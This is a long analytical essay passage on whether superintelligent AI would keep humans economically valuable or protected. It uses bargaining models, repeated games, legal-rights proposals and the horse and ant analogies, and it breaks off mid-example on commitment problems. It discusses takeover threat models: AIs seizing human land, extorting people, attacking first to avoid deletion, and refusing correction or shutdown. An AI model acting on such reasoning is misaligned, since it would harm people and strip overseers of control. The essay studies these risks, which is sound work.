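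- In the aggressive path, full automation takes 5 years and the take-off in growth comes sooner.
- In the last path, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail that only people can do. Wages collapse and later recover.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains these results as a race between automation and investment. Automation pushes wages down because more people compete for the remaining tasks, while investment pushes them up by giving people more equipment to work with. Wages can therefore fall even if AI never learns to do everything. In the baseline AGI scenario, they fall while economic growth rises towards 18 per cent a year.

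The two models differ on whether total wages can fall below their earlier level, probably because they start from different economies. Restrepo's pre-AGI workers need only their own skills, so they could always go back to working alone. Korinek and Suh's workers also need capital, and in the fast paths there is too little of it for the people automation has displaced.

As Smith reads Korinek and Suh, the collapse is large but not total. People lose the premium they earned for skills that nothing else could supply, but their work is still worth something. This agrees with Restrepo's cap, but what their work is worth may not be enough to pay for food. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage implies that some human labour keeps its value, but implies nothing about wages or the number of jobs.

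The last path matters most for restraint because if some essential tasks remained beyond AI, the AI would still need people, and their wages would reflect that need. Restrepo's first assumption rules out such tasks, while Korinek and Suh treat them as one possibility among several.

### New tasks and the preference for people

One reason to expect such a tail is that economies have repeatedly produced new kinds of work. Mohseni cites a 2018 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo for the possibility that new tasks for people will keep appearing as machines take over old ones. Smith points out that nearly everyone once farmed, and that nobody in 1950 had a job in digital media marketing. Sam Altman expects the same to happen again. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes him as saying that people will find "new things to do and new things to want".

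The historical record is good evidence about machines that could do only the tasks they were designed for. A tractor could not be used for marketing when marketing grew. A superintelligence could learn a new job at least as fast as a person, so new jobs would not by themselves keep people ahead of it.

A preference for human service is harder to automate away. Someone may want a human therapist because the therapist is human, and no improvement in AI changes that. Restrepo replies that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor for lack of that touch. His reply is convincing for medicine, where the patient mainly wants to get well, but less so for a friend's wedding speech or a football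 match, where the human effort is much of what people value.

But this preference is a human one. If people will pay extra for human singers and nurses, they can earn a living from one another, even in a very rich AI economy. An AI that only wanted to prove theorems would have no use for either. It could take people's land, removing both the singers and their audience, without losing anything it valued. The preference could support human wages as long as people control enough resources to pay them, but it gives the AI no reason to leave people those resources.

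Restrepo's category of bottleneck work has the same limitation, since it includes feeding and sheltering people. That work is essential to an economy that serves people, but an AI with other goals could do without most of it.

### Horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, argued in 2024 that gains from trade do not protect anyone whose resources a stronger party can take. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his main examples. Ricardo's principle did not save horses when cars arrived, and it did not stop Europeans from taking land from Native Americans, because Native Americans' labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". The principle also does not imply that people could produce more from a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could, and that comparison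 decided the example with food and designs.

The post reaches his conclusion but identifies a different problem with the argument from trade. In Ricardo's theory, countries gain from trade compared with being left alone, which assumes that each can refuse to trade and keep what it has. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still do best by following comparative advantage and having each country make what it gives up least to make. But whether the Portuguese benefited would depend entirely on him. So even an AI that valued human labour might take it by force, as the plantation owner does.

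Horses are the best-known test of whether being useful is enough to be kept. According to Mohseni, who cites a 2007 study by Kilby, the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. An unsourced reader comment under Mohseni's post puts the number of horses at about 20 million in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959.

Horses could pull carts as well in 1959 as in 1912, and they still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith notes that the calories to feed them got cheaper over the period, but city land for stables and the human time needed to look after them became too costly. People had better uses for that land and time, so they stopped keeping horses, which matches the limit on trade in the worked example.

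The decline of horses shows that a comparative advantage is not enough to protect those who have it. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to people. Horses owned no property, could not organise or vote, and bred only as much as their owners wanted, whereas people start with property, governments and weapons. If those still worked against a superintelligence, people could refuse to trade, as Ricardo's countries can; otherwise, their position would be much closer to that of horses.

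Horses also did not die out. The same comment puts their number today at about 6.65 million and suggests that people keep them because they enjoy riding. People keep these horses more because they like them than because they need their work, so the relationship is closer to care than to trade.

### Ants

Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, disputes the common argument that an AI would not trade with people because people do not trade with ants. Most people who make this argument mean that ants have nothing to offer, but Grace argues that ants could do a great deal of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops and carrying glue into cracks. People could not get this work by force, which would only let them kill the ants and take their dirt and crumbs.

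She estimates what the work might cost. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so paying them $5 might tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small animal's carcass, which is probably more than the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh. So the ants could clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

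Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell the ants what the job is or promise them payment, and an ant may not remember a deal for five minutes. Both sides would benefit if people could convey even a message as simple as "leave the house and there will be honey in the garden." An AI could easily explain such a deal to people, so the comparison with ants does not show that trade would fail.

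Her argument refutes the idea that a large gap in power or intelligence makes trade pointless. But communication is not enough to guarantee trade. People could direct horses by voice and rein and give them hay in return, but horses still lost their work. Dogs understand rewards even better, but people breed them to suit human wants instead of negotiating with them.

Ants can also get into places where nothing people have built can work as cheaply, and people may have no similar advantage to offer a superintelligence. Grace accepts that AI will probably do everything people can do at some point, and that people will then be less useful to it than ants could be to us. But she replies that this point may come well after AI becomes very powerful, which would leave people with niche uses for a while. The podcasters Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human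 Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of the case for trading with ants. The model supports part of that case because people keep earning wages in it, but their contribution shrinks to almost nothing compared with the AI's.

The overhead of working with people could outweigh even that contribution. Another comment under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares hiring people to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. An adult has to supervise, wait and risk losing the food, so the toddler's help could leave the adult worse off.

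Grace also describes a kind of trade that does not depend on skill. A creature that can do nothing useful can still offer to move out of the way so that nobody has to kill it. Likewise, people whose labour had become worthless could offer a superintelligence their land or a promise not to resist. In return for either, it would give up no more resources than it would need to take the land by force.

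## How dependence sets the terms of a bargain

People and a superintelligence have to agree on terms, whether people offer their work, their land or a promise not to resist. In the example with food and designs, comparative advantage gave only a range of possible terms. Bargaining theory is meant to predict where in such a range two parties will settle.

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known answer to how two parties should divide the gains from cooperating in 1950. It starts from each party's disagreement point, which is what that party gets if bargaining fails. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. Suppose Ann and Ben could earn $100 together, while alone Ann would earn $20 and Ben $40. Together they would earn $40 more than they would separately. The product of their gains is largest when each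 gains $20, so Ann gets $40 and Ben gets $60.

A later version of the theory allows for unequal bargaining power, which covers advantages such as being more patient or acting faster. If Ben has three-quarters of the bargaining power, he takes three-quarters of the $40, and Ann gets $30.

Ann gains from both of these deals because she can always go back to earning $20. But Nash recognised in a second paper in 1953 that a disagreement point also reflects what each party can do to the other. Suppose Ben can drive away all of Ann's customers, without losing anything himself, if they fail to agree. Her disagreement point falls to $0, and they now have $60 to gain by agreeing. Ben has three-quarters of the bargaining power, so he takes $45 and Ann gets $15, less than the $20 she earned before she met him. She accepts because she would otherwise earn nothing.

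Experiments with human bargainers give Nash's exact formula only mixed support, but Ann's problem doesn't depend on it. Under any rule, a party can refuse a deal that is worse than its disagreement point, and that point need not be what the party had before the two met.

### A model of people and AI

Mohseni uses this theory to ask whether dealing with an increasingly capable AI would leave people better off than they were before AI. In this model, disagreement is whatever happens when people and the AI stop cooperating, which need not be war. The model doesn't require open negotiation, only that each side's actions affect what the other gets.

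People get a share x of the world's resources, and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how much people can do with a given amount of resources. Welfare is 0 if people have nothing, rises quickly with the first resources they get, and then flattens out towards 1.

Before the AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so the baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. The AI's technology raises s, so people need fewer resources to live as well as before. The share they need to reach the baseline is x_h, which equals 1/s with this formula. If s is 10, people need a tenth of the resources.

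The remaining symbols describe the AI and what it needs:

- κ is the AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources when people cooperate.
- x̄ is the share of resources that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people get less than this, they stop contributing.
- θ is the AI's independence from people, between 0 and 1.
- α is the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI puts on human welfare, as against its own output. Mohseni calls it alignment and treats it as the degree of the AI's care.
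- γ is the cost that people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output.

With people's cooperation, the AI produces κ(1 − x). Without it, the AI produces only θ times as much from the same resources.

### When exchange can work without care

Suppose that an AI does not care about people at all and that they cannot hurt it. If it does without them, it can use all the resources but produces only θκ. If it gives them a share x that is large enough to keep them contributing, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, whereas people gain only if x is more than x_h. A share that leaves both sides better off exists if and only if

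θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where max(x̄, x_h) is the larger of the two shares.

Suppose s is 10 and x̄ is 0.05. People then need a twentieth of the resources to keep contributing and a tenth to be as well off as before, so exchange can work while θ is below 0.9. At θ = 0.7, the AI would produce 0.7κ alone and 0.8κ if it gave people a fifth of the resources, so both would gain. At θ = 0.95, it would produce 0.95κ alone and at most 0.9κ if it gave people enough to be as well off as before, so it would rather do without them.

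Capability cancels out of the condition because κ multiplies both what the AI produces with people and what it produces without them. A thousandfold rise in capability would not end the exchange if the AI still needed people as much as before. Better technology in human hands would help, because if s rose to 100, people would need only a hundredth of the resources to match the baseline, and exchange could work up to θ = 0.95. At θ = 1, exchange fails no matter how little people need, because every unit they get is a loss to the AI. Comparative advantage implies only that θ is below 1, but exchange requires θ to be below 1 by more than the share of resources people live on.

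People who can hurt the AI have more room. Mohseni shows that the AI will prefer some deal above the human baseline to a breakdown whenever

max(x̄, x_h) < 1 − θ + γ

This condition generalizes the earlier example, in which the AI left people alone because 15 plus 10 was more than 20. If the AI has no use for people's work, θ is 1 and the condition becomes x_h < γ. If the size of the threat is fixed, γ shrinks as the AI produces more.

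Land that an AI could not seize would give people the same kind of leverage as a threat. Suppose people could keep a fifth of the resources whatever happened, and the AI had no use for their labour. If bargaining broke down, the AI would lose a fifth of what it could produce with all the resources, so γ would be 0.2. With the AI's technology, people would need only a tenth of the resources to reach the baseline, so they could trade nearly half their land for that technology and still end up above it. Mohseni would not call this mutualism, because the AI would do even better if people didn't exist. It would still be a good outcome for people as long as they could hold the land.

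### Who gets the gain

The exchange condition shows only that some deal would benefit both sides. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer people just enough to get them to accept and keep working.

Suppose a breakdown would halve people's welfare, from 0.632 to 0.316. The AI can keep them contributing by giving them a twentieth of the resources, which yields a welfare of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.393. They accept because this is more than 0.316. Even if the AI depends on them completely, they end up with about 62 per cent of the welfare they had before the AI. If a breakdown did not reduce their welfare, they could refuse and keep 0.632, and the AI would have to match that to get their help.

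This is the extreme case, and the same formulas give much better results when bargaining power is more even. If it were equal and the AI were fully dependent, people would get about a quarter of the resources, and their welfare would be 0.92. The AI would need about 91 per cent of the bargaining power to push them below the baseline. But it needs less as it becomes more independent:

| The AI's independence (θ) | Bargaining power above which people fall below the baseline |
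|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.85 | 37% |

At θ = 0.9, people cannot stay above the baseline however the bargaining power is split.

People can stop benefiting from exchange well before the AI is independent enough to make a beneficial deal impossible. Mohseni traces one hypothetical path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together with the harm people would suffer if bargaining broke down. People on this path need a third of the resources, so exchange could in principle benefit them until the AI's independence reached 0.67, but it stops benefiting them at about 0.34.

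The same gap appears across a wide range of assumptions. Even without any care, 62 per cent of the 16,384 combinations of values that Mohseni tried allowed a deal that would leave both sides better off. The two sides reached such a deal in only 37 per cent, and the AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges that Mohseni chose for each quantity, so they don't estimate how likely a good deal is.

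If there were several AIs, competition among them could help people. Each would bid for people's cooperation, raising people's share of the resources until the winner gained nothing from winning, which happens at a share of 1 − θ. Competition could therefore give people up to half of the resources if θ is 0.5, but only a twentieth if θ is 0.95, which leaves their welfare at 0.393 again. Competition can raise people's share only as far as the AIs still need what people supply. AIs that were copies of one model, or were run by the same company, might not compete at all.

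### Suppliers who cannot be replaced

Humanity would also have to bargain as a single party to get these results, but in practice an AI would deal with particular mines, firms and governments. Mohseni considers several identical groups, any one of which could supply everything the AI needs. Each group names its terms, and the AI accepts the offer that asks for the least. If one group asks for more than its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, another can win the contract by asking for slightly less. The groups undercut one another until the chosen one gets only its disagreement point, however badly the AI needs the input.

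An AI's dependence gives a supplier leverage only if the supplier controls something the AI must have and cannot get from anyone else. Suppliers can gain that control by acting together, as a union does when it negotiates for all the workers in an industry, but an AI would have a reason to prevent this.

The proof applies to suppliers who can substitute for one another, but many suppliers in AI's supply chain cannot. A quartz mine can't undercut a chip factory, because the AI needs both. As long as the chain has many steps that only one group can perform, each of those groups can hold out for better terms, and leverage is spread more widely than the result about identical groups implies. People whose work the AI can easily replace still have little leverage.

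Leverage held by a few people does not protect everyone else. In one calculation by Mohseni, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls the AI's computing and its supply chain. The elite stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs a level of care, α, of at least 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. This gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest of the population has less than half as much bargaining power as the elite and would lose four times as large a fraction of its welfare in a breakdown. With the elite's figures for both, the rest of the population would need no care at θ = 0.5.

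The calculation bears on proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Whoever held that control, perhaps one government or a few companies, would keep leverage over the AI. Everyone else would then depend on how well that group treated them. The same is true if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, because everyone else would be bargaining with the people who control it.

### How much care a fully independent AI needs

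Once an AI can do everything people do and they cannot hurt it, only its care for them can keep them above the baseline. Leaving people the share x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own output and raises human welfare from 0 to 0.632. The AI prefers to do this only if α × 0.632 is more than (1 − α) × κx_h. Rearranging gives the least care that could be enough:

α = κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

An AI below this level would rather leave people with nothing, so the minimum applies under any bargaining rule. An AI with all the bargaining power needs more care than this. It chooses people's share for itself, so it must still want to give them more when they have almost a tenth of the resources, and by then extra resources add less to their welfare than the first ones did. At that point welfare is rising by 3.68 per unit of resources, so the requirement becomes κ/(κ + 3.68). With x_h at 0.1, the results are:

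| Capability (κ) | Least care under any bargaining rule | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The numbers rise because a more capable AI gives up more output by leaving people the same tenth, while people gain no more from that tenth. The AI gives up 0.1 units at κ = 1 and 10 units at κ = 100.

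The premise of insatiable goals matters here because greater capability would not make people's tenth any more valuable to an AI that already had all the resources it could use. When Mohseni repeated the calculations for AIs whose goals did not gain in value as capability rose, none of the 16,384 cases required an α of 0.9 or more, compared with 42 per cent when the goals did gain in value.

The requirement also stays bounded if people's productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. Suppose s rises from 10 to 1,000 as κ rises from 1 to 100. People then need only a thousandth of the resources, so the AI gives up 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 units, the same as at the start. The two requirements stay at 0.14 and 0.21 as long as s and κ grow at the same rate.

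Mohseni doubts that they could do so forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. That is eventually true, since a human body needs about 100 watts of food energy whatever the technology. But the limit may be a long way off. Feeding 8 billion people takes food energy equal to about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth, although crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them. Near-perfect care is therefore required at the far end of the scale, and the model cannot show how soon an AI would get there.

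With growth, an AI needs to care less about people to leave them enough, but it still needs to care somewhat. An independent AI that doesn't care about people loses output on every unit it leaves them, even if they need only a thousandth of the total. It would therefore leave them nothing unless they could make it lose more by taking everything.

The AI also has to care about the right thing. Training might lead it to care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. Mohseni shows that such an AI bargains like one with a lower α. If only half the weight in what it cares about responds to people's actual welfare, a nominal α of 0.95 works like 0.90. At κ = 100, the minimum is 0.94, so the AI falls below it even though its nominal α is just above.

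These values of α are meaningful only relative to a choice of units. If the AI's output were counted in units a tenth of the size, the same AI would have a κ of 10 instead of 1, and the least care required would be 0.61 instead of 0.14, although its behaviour would be the same. The table therefore doesn't show that an AI must be 94 per cent aligned. In any fixed units, however, the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, provided the premise of insatiable goals is true.

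### How much the assumptions carry

The algebra is simple, and its results mostly hold under a different bargaining rule. The exchange condition and the minimum level of care do not depend on Nash's solution. Mohseni tried another rule, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could gain. With equal bargaining power, exchange kept people above the baseline in 39 per cent of cases under that rule, compared with 36 per cent under Nash's. When θ was above 0.8, the typical α required was about 0.96 or 0.97 under both rules.

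Since κ drops out of the exchange condition, greater capability can end the exchange only by changing something else, such as θ or the bargaining power. Mohseni assumes but does not prove that both rise with capability, and the conclusion that exchange fails as AI becomes more capable depends on this assumption. Anyone who agrees with Lee that AI will need people for another 50 years can accept every theorem and still expect exchange to protect people for most of that time. The conclusion therefore depends more on the dispute over robots and chip factories than on the bargaining theory, and Mohseni recommends monitoring both AI's capability and how far it still depends on people.

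The standard also requires much more than survival. Welfare of 0.6 counts as a failure in this model, though people would have lost only 5 per cent of what they had before the AI. Even at 0.393, in the extreme case, people would be poorer but still alive. Someone who hoped only that dependence would keep humanity alive could point out that a fully dependent AI never pushes people below x̄, because it would then lose all its output. But an AI that depends on people only slightly would lose little by letting them die, and at θ = 1 it would lose nothing.

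After deriving the result about γ, Mohseni sets γ to zero, which may make people's position look worse than it is. This assumption means that the AI loses nothing in a breakdown and can still use all the resources. But in the worked example people keep half their welfare after a breakdown, which would be hard to do without keeping some resources. If the AI can't use those resources, γ should be above zero. Correcting this would give people somewhat more leverage, especially against an AI that was already close to independent.

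The model also assumes that people contribute fully if they get x̄ and not at all if they get slightly less, so an AI with all the bargaining power has no reason to give them more than x̄. Real workers get more done when they are healthy and well taught. A dependent AI might therefore benefit from treating them better than the minimum, at least where it needs skilled work that it can't easily check.

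### Whether an AI that doesn't need people would harm them

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. He accepts that harming people would become easier as AIs took over the economy. But people would also be less able to interfere, so he thinks harming them would become "less important". He compares people in that position to hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with the goals of anyone in a modern economy. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, other people might have a reason to oppose them, but at present they have none.

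This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would attack people because they threatened it, but a weaker one to the fear that it would take their resources. Hunter-gatherers once lived across most of the habitable world, and their weakness didn't stop farmers and states that wanted the land from taking nearly all of it.

Barnett anticipates a similar objection, that people clear forests and kill the animals in them without any wish to harm animals. He gives three reasons to think people would fare better:

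- People can negotiate, make agreements and organise, which would make it easier to fit them into a world run by AIs.
- AIs might develop a norm against harming weaker agents, because each of them could one day be outclassed by a newer one.
- People might enhance themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers, and so keep up.

People can negotiate and animals can't, but that ability guarantees people only what they would get without a deal. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this objection in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, where he argues that a "negotiated solution" can amount to extortion. The AIs could offer not to attack in return for most of what people own, and both sides would prefer that deal to a war. Byrnes also argues that most humans want to follow the norms around them, but AIs without that motive would obey only enforceable rules.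 Human enhancement might work for some people, but it would help the rest only if the enhanced people cared about them.

Barnett replied that even extortion would probably not leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He expects people could at least secure a comfortable retirement, though he admits he has not fully defended this claim. The example of Ann and Ben shows that one side can lose even when the total grows. Together they earn $100 instead of $60, but Ann ends up with less than she started with because Ben can threaten what she already has. AIs might create enough wealth to provide well for people, but whether people receive it depends on their disagreement point (what they would have if no deal were reached) or on whether the AI cares about them.

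People could still live well on a small share of a very large total. Commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* in April 2024, Barnett complained that the word "disempowerment" does not distinguish violent takeovers from a world where people receive less than 1 per cent of income but live very well. The model supports this distinction, because if s rose to 200, 1 per cent of the resources would give people a welfare of 0.86, well above the baseline.

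Mohseni largely accepts Barnett's objection for cases where an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. The relationship would then stop being a mutualism, since the AI gains nothing from it, but the breakdown would leave people no worse off than their baseline. They would end up worse off only if the AI wanted their resources, which it could get without a war, as in Smith's energy market.

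The disagreement therefore comes down to whether the AI's goals are insatiable. Barnett does not limit his argument to AIs with modest goals, but it is convincing only for them. An AI that could always use more land would not ignore people's land just because the owners were harmless.

An AI with a limited goal that cares little about people might leave them rich and still refuse to let them correct it or switch it off. Suppose people put half the weight in their welfare on having that control, and no amount of wealth would make up for losing all of it. An AI with all the bargaining power accepts correction only if its care for people, α, is high enough for it to tolerate the interference. By Mohseni's formula, if full human control would change what the AI does 10 per cent of the time, an α of 0.17 is always enough for it to accept that control. At 90 per cent, it may need an α of 0.64.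 The required α does not rise with the AI's capability, but it does rise as oversight gets better at changing the AI's behaviour.

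## Whether promises and laws can outlast dependence

People could strike a deal with an AI while it still needs them, and write the terms into law. The deal would protect people after that need ends only if the AI still kept to it. David Hume considered a similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. Zagorac calls this passage controversial in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*.

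Hume's conclusion follows from his account of the origin of justice, in which people keep rules about property and promises because each gains when everyone keeps them. A farmer stays off his neighbour's field because he wants the neighbour to stay off his. He has no such reason to stay off the field of a neighbour who can neither help nor harm him. *Hume on Resentment* reads Hume as limiting true society to people who are roughly equal and whose interests help to shape its rules.

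Immanuel Kant grounded justice in the capacity to reason and to choose one's own ends. Hume's creatures are rational, so on Kant's view nobody may treat them as mere tools, however weak they are. Kant gives the more attractive account of what the strong owe the weak. But Hume's passage can also be read as a prediction of what the strong will do, and Kant's argument changes that prediction only if the strong act on it. If a superintelligence respected people for Kant's reasons, its own values would be restraining it, much as they would if it cared about people. Hume did not think gentleness was reliable either, and wrote that Europeans, tempted by their superiority over Native Americans, had thrown off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

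### Keeping a promise for the sake of the next one

Two parties who don't care about each other can still keep their promises if they expect to deal with each other again. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a trade without courts. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each does better by cheating, so both cheat and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

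Repeating the trade can change the result. Suppose each party cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Game theorists use these symbols:

- T, for temptation, is what a party gets by cheating a partner who cooperates, here 5.
- R, for reward, is what each gets when both cooperate, here 3.
- P, for punishment, is what each gets when neither cooperates, here 1.
- d, the discount factor, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. It is lower for a party that is impatient or expects the relationship to end.

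Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating now is worth T, plus P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating only if d is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At d = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating 9. At d = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the promise fails.

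As an AI becomes able to do without people, its reward from cooperating (R) falls towards what it would get alone (P). To sustain cooperation, the discount factor d must be at least 0.875 if R drops to 1.5, and at least 0.975 if R drops to 1.1. Once R equals P, no party that discounts the future at all will cooperate. A superintelligence might be extremely patient, since it could plan over millions of years, but patience gives it a reason to keep cooperating only if its partner still adds something.

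### Giving AIs legal rights

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the relationship between people and capable AIs starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Current law lets an AI's owner delete or retrain it at will, and the owner will want to if the AI's goals differ from their own. An AI that foresees this has a reason to disable people first. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

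Punishing AIs for bad behaviour would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but only with certain payoffs. Suppose people could gain 5,000 by exploiting an AI that obeys them. If the law made them give the AI 1,500 of that, the AI would obey, since it would get only 1,000 by fighting. People would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if exploitation yielded only 3,999, giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave people with 2,999, so they would not choose to do so. Salib and Goldstein add that AIs would not trust such a right anyway, because people would lose by honouring it and could repeal it.

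They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them, as companies already can. Contracts let each party trust the other, because a court can order whoever breaks one to pay damages. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue stops people from bargaining by threatening to destroy the AI.

No court could enforce a contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other, since the victim of a breach might not survive to sue. But courts could enforce many small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In the illustration, each deal is worth 3 to each side, while an attack could bring the attacker 5,000 but would end the series. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more from trade than it could have by attacking.

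There is some evidence that trade can discourage violence between groups of people who gain from each other. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This research is not evidence of how a party behaves once it no longer gains from the other.

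The arithmetic is also sensitive to discounting, which Salib and Goldstein leave out. They suggest that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But at a discount factor of 0.999 per round, an endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth only 3,000 today, which is less than an attack, so no number of rounds would be enough. The outcome depends on how much the trade is worth each year. If both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year, 100 deals a year are worth about 6,000 today, which is more than an attack, but 50 deals a year are worth only about 3,000.

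Even if trade is worth 6,000, each side does better by attacking if it is sure that the other will attack, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If both have to choose at the start, each should choose peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade were worth 10,000, a likelihood of one in six would be enough. Contract rights therefore make peace possible, and more trade makes it easier to reach, but suspicion could still prevent it.

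A bigger problem is that the model treats an attacker's gain as a fixed 5,000. An AI that could run an economy by itself would seize people's resources and then go on producing. Suppose it gets 3 a round by trading with people and could produce 2.9 a round without them. Trade would then add only 0.1 a round, so it would take 50,000 rounds to make up for the 5,000 the AI gave up by not attacking. If the AI could produce 3 a round alone, trade would never make up for it.

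Salib and Goldstein largely accept this limit. They restrict their proposal to AIs of "moderate power", which people cannot reliably control but which would run a real risk by attacking. They exclude more powerful systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and might have nothing to fear from them. They add that a superintelligence could still count as moderately powerful if comparative advantage kept people valuable to it. People's contribution would then have to be worth more to the AI than the resources they live on, as the exchange condition requires. The proposal is most useful while AIs are dangerous but still need people.

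### A law that AIs need among themselves

Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that law might protect people even after they had nothing to sell. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing a future among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people don't need the locals to want their labour or share their values, as long as the locals respect their property. For this to work, Hanson says, the robots must use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

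In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would need the law because of one another. If a group of AIs robbed people, he says, every AI would have to wonder whether it might be next, and that fear would discourage all of them from working and investing. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies, according to AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview about his post.

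Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution to take it, and could win a war if Alaska resisted. He thinks they refrain mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. He also points to the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years.

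AIs could, however, keep property secure among themselves while denying that security to people. The Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed, so output would have fallen even if nobody else had feared losing theirs. If people only collected rent, taking their property would reduce output only if AIs feared the same treatment. They might not, because humans and AIs are easy to tell apart and no AI could end up in the human group.

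Assadi considers this objection and doubts that conflict would divide AIs from people. Most possible divisions of the world never lead to war, he says, and mixed groups of people and AIs might have more in common than all AIs do. He thinks denying AIs rights makes this division more likely because it gives them a shared grievance against people. Under his proposal, AIs could also demand wages, so a company could recover its training costs only from AIs that wanted to pay it back. He expects this to strengthen the commercial incentive to align AIs. It might, but an AI that wants to repay its maker does not necessarily care about anyone else.

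History partly supports the reply. The United States took most Native American land while property became steadily safer for the settlers who received it. Slave states had detailed laws protecting owners and treated other people as property. Assadi answers that breaking treaties with the Cherokee harmed Americans, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars with them grew worse. But this harm depended on the tribes' ability to fight or refuse to negotiate, so breaking promises to people who could do neither would not cause it.

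Assadi grants that his argument would fail if one AI quickly outgrew everyone else, since it would have no other AIs to reassure, or if AIs could coordinate perfectly, since they would no longer need property law to manage their relations. He puts the chance of a rapid feedback loop of AI improving its own software at 5 to 10 per cent, and expects AIs to enter the economy gradually and unevenly. If he is right, the argument has some force, because AIs mixed into human firms would have contracts and debts that are hard to separate from people's. AIs might also protect useless owners because, as Barnett argued, newer models could outclass those AIs in turn. How far rivalry among AIs would preserve that reason depends on which AIs spread.

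The law could also fail people without anyone abolishing it. Governments tax property and rezone land all the time without destroying trust in ownership. AIs with enough influence over the law could use the same methods to reduce what people own, a little each year. And in Smith's energy market, secure property rights would not protect people who have no savings or land.

### Why a growing power cannot promise today's terms

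Even a sincere promise can be worthless if the party making it is getting stronger. The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995 as one reason rational states go to war. According to Mohseni, Goldstein has argued separately that AI and humanity are unusually likely to face both commitment problems and failures caused by each side not knowing what the other can do.

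Suppose people and an AI divide 100 units this year and 100 next year. Each side loses 20 units in a war, and the winner takes everything from then on. People would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but a war next year with probability only 0.2.

- If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120.
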